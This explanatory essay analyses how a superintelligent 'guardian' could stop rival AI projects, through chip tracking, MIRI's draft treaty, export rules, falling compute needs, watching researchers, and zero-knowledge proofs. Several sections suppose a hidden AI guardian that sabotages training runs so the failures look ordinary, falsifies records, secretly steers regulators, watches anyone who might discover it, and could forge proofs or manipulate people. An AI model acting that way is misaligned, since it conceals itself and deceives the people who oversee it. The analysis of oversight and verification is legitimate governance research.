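A guardian that wants to stop rival superintelligences has to find undeclared laboratories. It could read the messages of everyone able to work in one, or it could look for the computers, which is much less intrusive. If that were enough, the guardian could watch a few thousand buildings and leave almost everybody alone. Whether it is enough depends on how much computing power a rival would need, and that amount keeps falling.

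### Why advanced chips are easy to watch

Advanced AI chips are a chokepoint, a scarce input that a dangerous activity needs and few suppliers control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, describes how few suppliers there are. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can make the kind used in most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so a monitor could not rely on these companies alone.

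AI chips are also easy to count. Unlike bacteria, they don't multiply, and many have serial numbers. Their large memory and specialised circuits distinguish them from phone chips, so a guardian could track them without tracking everybody's phone. Thousands of them in one place use enough electricity for outsiders to notice.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early three-part scheme for using all this to check how companies train AI.

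1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps enough records of each training run to show inspectors how it produced those weights.
3. Inspectors monitor the supply chain, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of chips.

Shavit's scheme doesn't affect consumer computers and is designed to keep developers' models and data confidential. A year later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examined computing power as a way to govern AI in general. Several detailed proposals followed in 2025 and 2026, and MIRI's treaty is among the strictest.

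### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, under a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, in a training run. The last column uses the treaty's fairly optimistic assumptions about how efficiently the chips run.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
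|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor it | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The treaty's upper limit on training compute is low enough that it would have banned V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

No one could keep chips with more total computing power than sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every larger cluster to a declared site and register its location and the type and number of its chips. The country would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had watched it being destroyed.

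A register only contains what owners report, so inspectors need other ways to check it. One way is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 km from the server. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays.

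Satellites and electricity records can reveal large unregistered sites. Inside a registered site, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun part of a training job to check the declared result. They could also require slow cables between the chips. This would make training impractical but still allow inference (running a finished model), because training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange much more data.

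Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access because they expect chip owners to get around today's remote monitoring. They think secure monitoring built into the chips would take another two to five years to develop. If inspectors couldn't verify what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

This treaty would also forbid anyone from building a guardian, but its terms are a useful list of what an acknowledged guardian could demand once it existed.

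### Chip tracking in American law and Nvidia's software

Existing rules require far less. By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop people from smuggling AI chips to China. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

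That need not mean a signal from each chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as alternatives. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The text also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

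The chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, recalls that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it.

Nvidia already has software for this, called Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA (2026) presents it as a tool for managing large numbers of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, it uses data from the chips and network delays to estimate the chips' locations. Customers install it themselves, and it also records power use and how hard the chips are working. It cannot switch a chip off, a choice that Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, attributes to worries about hidden kill switches.

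Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the number of chips covered at more than 100,000, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no timetable, and that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

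American officials tried to close that last gap in November. Under a new Commerce Department rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will rent more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Somebody has to check the customers to enforce the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers customers who train models for a restricted company. If a data centre won't give information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know that something is wrong. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers should keep records of the data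 centre's checks on who owns its customers.

So even a rule about hardware soon leads to questions about people, though at this stage the people are mostly companies and their owners.

### How fast the chokepoint weakens

Chips are useful to watch only while a dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is

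t = ln F / ln r

Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3-fold a year for efficiency gains, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. Later estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their estimate of efficiency gains was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Figures from December 2025 include about 6-fold a year from Epoch AI and 16- to 60-fold from MIRI, though the highest figures are tentative.

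| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time to fall 100-fold | Time to fall 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

After a 100-fold fall in the compute needed for training, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²², and anyone could train it without approval under MIRI's treaty. After a 1,000-fold fall, a project that once needed 10,000 H100s would need 10, fewer than the treaty's limit of 16.

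The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A researcher can hold constant either how well a model predicts text or how well it does on a set of tests, and better training data might improve one much more than the other. The estimates also depend on which models the researcher compares. Someone who matches last year's best model can copy its methods and perhaps train on its answers, so the computing power needed to catch up may fall much faster than the computing power needed to do something new. A guardian has to worry about both, because the computing power needed to do something new affects when a superintelligence first becomes possible, and the computing power needed to catch up affects how soon everybody else can build one.

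None of these rates has to continue. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computing needed 7.2-fold by itself, which equals nearly two years of progress at 3-fold a year. Another discovery like that could ruin a monitoring system with very little warning.

Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need today, and this is even less certain than how fast that requirement will fall. If it needed 10 million H100 chips, a 1,000-fold fall would still leave a site with 10,000 chips, which a guardian could probably find. If it needed 10,000, the same fall would leave a 10-chip machine that draws about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home car chargers.

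### A million small owners

As the threshold falls, there are more places to check. The middle column of this table gives the largest number of clusters that could exist, calculated by dividing 20.2 million chips, each treated as one H100, into equal clusters. The real numbers are much lower because most chips are in large data centres. The last column gives the treaty's assessment of how hard clusters of each size are to find.

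| Chips in each cluster | Largest possible number of clusters | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 200 | Easy |
| 10,000 | About 2,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | About 20,000 | Unclear |
| 100 | About 200,000 | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | About 1.3 million | Challenging |

A guardian could check 2,000 large sites mainly by watching buildings. Small clusters might belong to universities, start-ups or wealthy hobbyists, and some would be in homes. To find them, the guardian would have to go through sales records, question dealers and investigate individual buyers. The treaty asks governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of chips outside the large clusters, because its drafters expect few such chips to be missing.

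Below that level, there is no chokepoint. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept improving. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of these computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. A guardian that had to watch every home computer would be close to Bostrom's high-tech panopticon, though it would see only what people did with their computers.

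### From equipment to researchers

To stop the threshold from falling, MIRI's proposed treaty would ban research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on faster or more efficient AI chips, with exceptions for narrower uses such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics, track their employment, and station auditors in some organisations.

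Watching chips alone would not enforce such a ban. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than 8 H100 chips provide. A data centre monitor would miss such experiments. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale requires a larger machine, which is easier to find.

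Scher lists 28 measures that might help enforce a research ban. Only five of them check what declared chips are doing. Many of the others involve watching people:

- Governments could use communications intelligence and financial records to look for secret hiring or chip rentals.
- Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers.
- Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones.
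- Undercover agents could offer them illegal projects to see who accepted.
- Interviewers might use lie detectors, though Scher admits that these are not reliable.

Watching researchers is far more intrusive than measuring a building's electricity, but it might affect only tens of thousands of people. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a 1,000-fold fall that would have taken 6.3 years would take 63. At the 60-fold rate, it would take about 17 years instead of 1.7. Watching these researchers closely might therefore let a guardian delay watching millions of computer owners.

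The guess may be too optimistic, because progress may not slow in proportion to effort, particularly if the most determined researchers are the ones who continue. AI systems could also take over the research. Scher points out that a secret project would then need only computers, and a guardian that had been watching researchers would have to go back to looking for small clusters. That search would at least be easier to justify, since few people object to close surveillance of an AI.

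Watching chips can also turn into watching people without any new equipment. To make sure nobody uses an existing AI for banned research, Scher considers scanning everything people type into AI systems and everything they get back. A classifier that looked for chip designs would also have to process a teenager's questions about her boyfriend. Software could do nearly all of this and pass only suspicious cases to a person, but the guardian would still be watching everyone who used AI. The treaty's drafters hope to avoid this by stopping before any AI can do dangerous research.

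They accept that governments could misuse their system for authoritarian ends, but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power much more. Scher also warns of political repression. An acknowledged guardian would have the same tools, and even people who trusted its aims would have reason to worry about who else might use them.

### What each guardian could do

Both guardians can watch power lines, factories and data centres. They differ more in what they can ask for and how they can act on what they find.

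| Task | Acknowledged guardian | Hidden guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Order owners to register them | Read sales, customs and tracking records |
| Check a training run | Send inspectors and demand the records | Break into the computers, or infer what they are doing |
| Stop a dangerous project | Order it to halt | Make it fail in a way that looks ordinary |
| Learn of a secret cluster | Offer rewards to informants | Watch the people who might know |
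| Account for its own chips | Register them | Keep them off every register, or disguise what they do |

As with nuclear sites, a register would let the acknowledged guardian concentrate on unregistered clusters. The guardian could also offer rewards for tips. A bill that the US Senate passed in May 2026 would give informants 10 to 30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

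An open guardian would face more resistance, since a compulsory register gives people who distrust the guardian a reason to hide their chips. If 1% of 1.3 million small owners refused to register, the guardian would have to look closely at many innocent buyers to find the 13,000 unregistered clusters.

The hidden guardian would have trouble stopping projects quietly. Suppose one large training run in five normally fails for ordinary reasons. If the guardian ruins the same project five times in a row, the engineers will see a run of failures that would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 tries. They will check the hardware, compare records, and perhaps move the work to another data centre. The guardian then has to watch those engineers and anybody they ask for help, which may include people at the chip maker. It could degrade the results slightly instead, but an inspector who reran part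 of the job elsewhere might get a better result and wonder why.

### How much existing records would help

A hidden guardian could get much of the information that registration would provide by reading existing records. Nvidia's software reports where chips are, data centres keep records about their customers, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Every new tracking law would add to these records. A hidden guardian that could read them all might know almost as much about large commercial sites as an open one that had ordered the owners to register.

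A hidden guardian might know more if it could break into the computers and read the training code directly. An open guardian could do the same, but if it had promised to respect trade secrets, it might have to rely on proofs that reveal only whether a training run obeyed the rules.

The records are much weaker for the chips that matter most. Many advanced chips have no known owner, smugglers have good reason to keep false records or none, and a hidden guardian could not ask honest owners to come forward.

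Better records would also make a hidden guardian easier to find. Inspectors looking for unregistered clusters might come across the guardian's own, and an official who matched chip sales against the register might notice that some chips were missing. If the guardian ran on other people's machines, software that recorded each chip's workload could show that a supposedly idle machine was busy. The guardian would have to falsify these records or watch whoever checked them.

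Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger comes from 30,000 AI researchers. Suppose also that 500,000 engineers and officials, including 20,000 of those researchers, could discover a hidden guardian. An acknowledged guardian that met no resistance would watch only the 30,000 researchers. A hidden one would also watch everyone who could discover it, for a total of 510,000 people, or 17 times as many. If existing records let it rule out nine in ten of the 480,000 who aren't researchers, it would watch 78,000 people, still 2.6 times as many. But if training became so cheap that 20 million programmers were dangerous, and 450,000 of the potential discoverers were among them, the acknowledged guardian would watch 20 million people and the hidden one only 50,000 more.

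## Proofs and limited disclosures that need the watched party's help

An inspector who checks that a company isn't training a banned AI may end up reading its trade secrets and its employees' complaints about their managers. Cryptographers have found ways to answer one question about a secret without revealing the rest. An acknowledged guardian might use these methods to check on many people and laboratories while seeing very little of what they do. A hidden guardian would find this harder, because most of the methods work only if the party being checked takes part.

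### Structured transparency

Structured transparency means releasing only the information a purpose needs, and only to the party entitled to it. Bostrom hoped it could keep a standby surveillance system from falling under one party's control. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) divides it into five components and illustrates each using the example of a letter.

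| Component | What it does | In a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Lets someone process information without seeing it | The envelope, which the postal service delivers unopened |
| Output privacy | Stops the recipient from working out more than the sender meant to reveal | The sender leaves sensitive details out |
| Input verification | Shows that the information came from the right source | The signature |
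| Output verification | Shows that nobody tampered with the information on the way | The wax seal |
| Flow governance | Guarantees that the information goes only to its intended use | A safe with a combination that only the recipient knows |

Ordinary inspection often fails to protect input privacy because the fact an inspector needs comes bundled with others. A video that shows a suspect in a shop also shows everyone else there. If a trusted outsider reviews the video in place of the police, the outsider still sees everyone, and somebody has to oversee the outsider.

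Software can sometimes let a guardian learn the one fact it needs without seeing the rest of the data. A guardian looking for people trying to make a plague might ask a company that makes DNA to order to prove that none of the month's orders matched a list of dangerous sequences. The company would not have to reveal what its customers had bought. The guardian would check just as many customers as if it had read the orders, but it would learn much less about each one.

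### Two cups of marbles

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual way to prove that 8,633 isn't prime is to show that it equals 89 × 97, which reveals the factors. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain that a prover can avoid revealing them by answering questions the checker chooses at random.

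*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014, applies zero-knowledge proofs to checking nuclear warheads. Portside's *A New Way to Verify Nuclear Weapons, With Math* quotes the game the researchers use to explain it. Alice has two cups of marbles, say 30 in each, and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number without telling him the number.

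1. Alice secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets.
2. Bob chooses at random which cup goes into which bucket.
3. Alice pours the cups into the buckets, and Bob counts 100 marbles in each.

Bob would have counted 100 whatever number the cups held, so the count tells him only that they match.

Suppose Alice is cheating, and the cups hold 30 and 20 marbles. She can put 70 marbles in one bucket and 80 in the other, and hope that Bob pairs them with the cups the way she planned. If he does, he counts 100 in each. Otherwise he counts 110 and 90, and catches her. She has a 1/2 chance of getting through each round, so Bob catches her about 97% of the time within five rounds and 99.9% within ten. These odds hold only if Bob chooses after Alice has filled the buckets and she doesn't know his choice beforehand.

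### From marbles to warheads

Governments have good reason to keep inspectors' instruments away from their warheads. In 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its warheads. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the publications that followed are probably the most precise public source on how a real nuclear weapon is built.

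The 2014 design uses neutrons instead of marbles. An inspector wants to know whether an object matches a warhead she already accepts as genuine. Before she arrives, the owner exposes two sets of detectors to neutrons so that each set holds the complement of a genuine warhead's image. She chooses which set goes behind which object, and a neutron beam then passes through both objects. If the objects match, every detector shows the count it would have shown if the beam had met nothing.

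In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead. Their seven detectors were tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to tamper with. A matching arrangement of cubes passed. Three fakes, which had their cubes reversed, an extra steel cube or a missing one, failed. A genuine object would produce a mismatch as large as any of theirs less than once in a million billion tries.

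In the fourth fake, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and a genuine object would have produced that mismatch 1.3% of the time. An inspector would have caught the fake by rejecting any result that a genuine object would produce less than 5% of the time, but would have missed it with a 1% limit. With the 5% limit, however, an honest owner would have about a 23% chance of failing at least one of five tests.

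Philippe and colleagues also worked out the odds for larger inspections. Suppose there are n objects, only the reference warhead is genuine, and the owner has prepared a matching set of detectors for each fake. If the detectors overlook a mismatch with probability β, the owner gets through a round with probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and β at 10%, that is 19%.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories describe several problems with the 2014 design in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. Each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors can't repeat it as freely as a computer repeats a calculation. A failed test also leaks secrets. If somebody forgot to switch on the beam, the inspector would see the owner's entire preload and could reconstruct the warhead's image from it. In Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by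 game of marbles*, John Finney of University College London counts such leaks as an advantage, because an owner who altered the preloads would risk exposing the warhead's design.

Marleau and colleagues' most basic objection is that the test shows only that the objects are alike, so they could all be the equivalent of an empty container. Inspectors therefore need at least one warhead they trust is real, perhaps taken from a missile they choose, and they have to keep track of it from then on.

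Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later tested another method, which puts a foil containing unknown amounts of the warhead's materials in the path of the radiation so that the foil's signal mixes with the warhead's. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports these proof-of-concept tests. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025), by Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, describes a system that used the neutrons an object gives off by itself, and that correctly accepted one object and rejected another. New START inspectors checked missiles and bombers and never used any of these methods on warheads.

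### Proofs about AI models

Checks on AI can follow the same order, with the developer committing first and the inspector choosing afterwards. To commit to a file, a developer publishes a short code calculated from it. The code doesn't reveal the file, but it will no longer match if the developer changes the file.

A developer could commit in this way to its training records, for example by publishing a code for each of 1,000 parts of a training run. Inspectors could then rerun some parts chosen at random. If 20 parts were false, rerunning 100 would catch at least one about 88% of the time. But the inspectors would need a tenth of the original computing power, and they would see the data and weights for every part they reran. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so even an accurate record may not match its rerun exactly.

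A zero-knowledge proof of training would keep the data and weights secret, but it would take much longer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method for fine-tuning (further training a finished model) that saves time by changing only a small set of added weights. Proving each step takes about 17 or 31 seconds, depending on how many weights are added, so proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days. A laptop can then check the combined proof in about 0.13 seconds.

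Liang and colleagues don't prove anything about the training. They prove how well the finished model does on a test.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the model's design and on how to score it.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test passages.
4. The developer runs the model on them and produces a score and a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof, without ever seeing the weights.

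The largest model the researchers considered has 13 billion weights. For a test of 512 tokens (pieces of words), or about a page of text, the proof would take about 131 seconds on one chip, and the auditor could check it in under half a second. The developer would also need roughly half an hour to commit to the weights, but only once. The researchers estimated these times by timing the main operations separately on artificial numbers and adding up the results, rather than timing a complete proof for a real model.

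A serious test would be much longer than a page. At the same speed, 10,000 pages would take 15 days on one chip, though a developer could split the work among many chips. Larger models would also take longer. Committing to one with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek's V3, would take about a day if the method worked at that scale.

Secure hardware could be much faster, because nobody would have to turn the calculation into a proof. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that runs a program without letting even the computer's owner see inside. It can sign a statement of which program ran, so an auditor could get a test result without seeing the model. But the auditor would have to trust the chip and its maker. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secret keys from Intel's enclaves.

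### What a hidden guardian cannot ask

Alice has to fill the buckets before Bob can check anything, and a warhead's owner has to prepare the detectors. An AI company has to commit to its weights and use its own computing power for the proof. Someone also has to ask the company a question it could not have predicted, and the company has to answer it.

A hidden guardian can't ask without revealing that somebody wants to know. If it needs to find out whether two cups hold the same number of marbles, it has to look in the cups. It could limit what it learns by using software that counts the marbles, reports only whether the numbers match, and deletes the counts. But the software would still have had access to everything, and nobody outside could check that it had deleted anything.

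A hidden guardian could make some use of proofs that other people had asked for, but the marble game convinces only Bob, since he and Alice might have agreed on his choices beforehand. Marleau and colleagues note that cryptographers design such exchanges so that a record of one proves nothing to a third party. To rely on the game, the guardian would have to watch Bob as well, to make sure his choices were random.

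The proofs in zkLLMPoT are files that anyone can check, so a hidden guardian could check them unnoticed. But it would learn only the answers to questions somebody had already thought to ask. It would also need to know that the auditor had not told the developer about the test in advance.

### A regulator that asks on its behalf

A hidden guardian could get answers through a human institution. Suppose it suspects one of 1,000 AI laboratories of building a rival. It might steer a regulator's advisers to an article recommending a certain test, and the regulator might then require all 1,000 laboratories to take it. The suspect would not stand out, and the other 999 would reveal very little. In an earlier example, a guardian needed about 5,000 ordinary inspections to disguise 100 discoveries. Proofs could make that kind of disguise much less intrusive.

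This could work for any danger that a regulator already had reason to ask about. The guardian would have to watch the regulator's staff in case one of them wondered where the question had come from, but there might be, say, 300 officials, far fewer than the employees of 1,000 laboratories. An unusual question would be harder to arrange, because a regulator that suddenly asked about a kind of attack no scientist had imagined would have to explain why, and the question might give somebody the idea for the attack.

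The guardian could instead reveal itself to a few officials, much as the CIA had people working with it inside Crypto AG. If ten people knew, the chance of exposure over 50 years would be about 0.2% at Grimes's lowest leak rate and about 12% at the highest. The officials might also refuse to help, or decide that the public had a right to know.

Either way, the laboratories would know that a regulator was checking them, and some would try to evade the checks. The guardian would still be hidden, but part of its surveillance would be in the open, and that part would let it see less.

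### What the owner leaves out

A proof covers only what its owner committed to, so it has the same gap as inspections that miss undeclared sites. In their slides *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) distinguish whether a declaration is correct from whether it is complete. Their method can show that a declared warhead is genuine. They call finding covert warheads very important but don't discuss it.

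An AI company could commit to a harmless model, pass every test, and train a dangerous model on other computers. It could also commit to one model and sell access to another, although separate systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT can prove that a particular answer came from the committed model. Even the committed model might be dangerous in a way the tests didn't cover. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

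The gap is probably wider for individuals. A chemist could prove that her laboratory account had never bought a certain ingredient, then pay cash for it somewhere else. To rule that out, the guardian would need records from every seller or a camera on the chemist.

Proofs are more useful when the guardian has an independent count of what they should cover. Suppose manufacturers' records show that a company owns 10,000 AI chips, and the company proves that 9,900 of them did only permitted work. The guardian can then ask about the other 100 without learning anything more about the 9,900.

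### Proofs from the guardian to the public

People could also ask the guardian for proofs. Trask and colleagues describe verified voting, in which an election authority publishes the result with cryptographic evidence that the count included each person's vote. An acknowledged guardian could commit to a log of its surveillance every day and then prove statements about the log without naming anyone in it. It might prove that it had listened inside fewer than 5,000 homes that month, and that a judge had signed an order for each one. Inspectors could then check published limits on surveillance more easily, because they would not have to see the same private information as the guardian.

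Flow governance could add a stronger limit. The guardian could encrypt its recordings and divide the key among five institutions, so that nobody could open a recording unless three of them agreed.

But the guardian could leave things out of its log, like a police officer who keeps a secret list on paper. To make omissions easier to detect, other people could build the cameras and microphones, and each device could sign and number its recordings so that a missing entry would leave a gap. A guardian that could make its own sensors or break into people's phones would not need the official devices.

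A superintelligent AI might also be able to forge the proofs. Liang and colleagues assume that neither party has unlimited computing power, and their system relies partly on the discrete logarithm, a mathematical problem that no known method solves quickly on an ordinary computer. A guardian might discover such a method and keep it secret. The marble game doesn't have this weakness, because even a superintelligent Alice could only guess the result of a coin toss she hadn't seen. But a guardian that watches everyone might well see the coin, so people would need to toss it somewhere the guardian couldn't see.

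A hidden guardian has nobody to prove anything to, but it could publish cryptographic commitments disguised as random digits and open them if somebody discovered it.

Even perfect proofs about what a guardian sees would not limit what it does. Trask and colleagues warn that a malicious party could analyse people's online activity in encrypted form and still use the results to manipulate them. A guardian might prove that it had never read a private message while steering millions of people away from subjects it thought dangerous.
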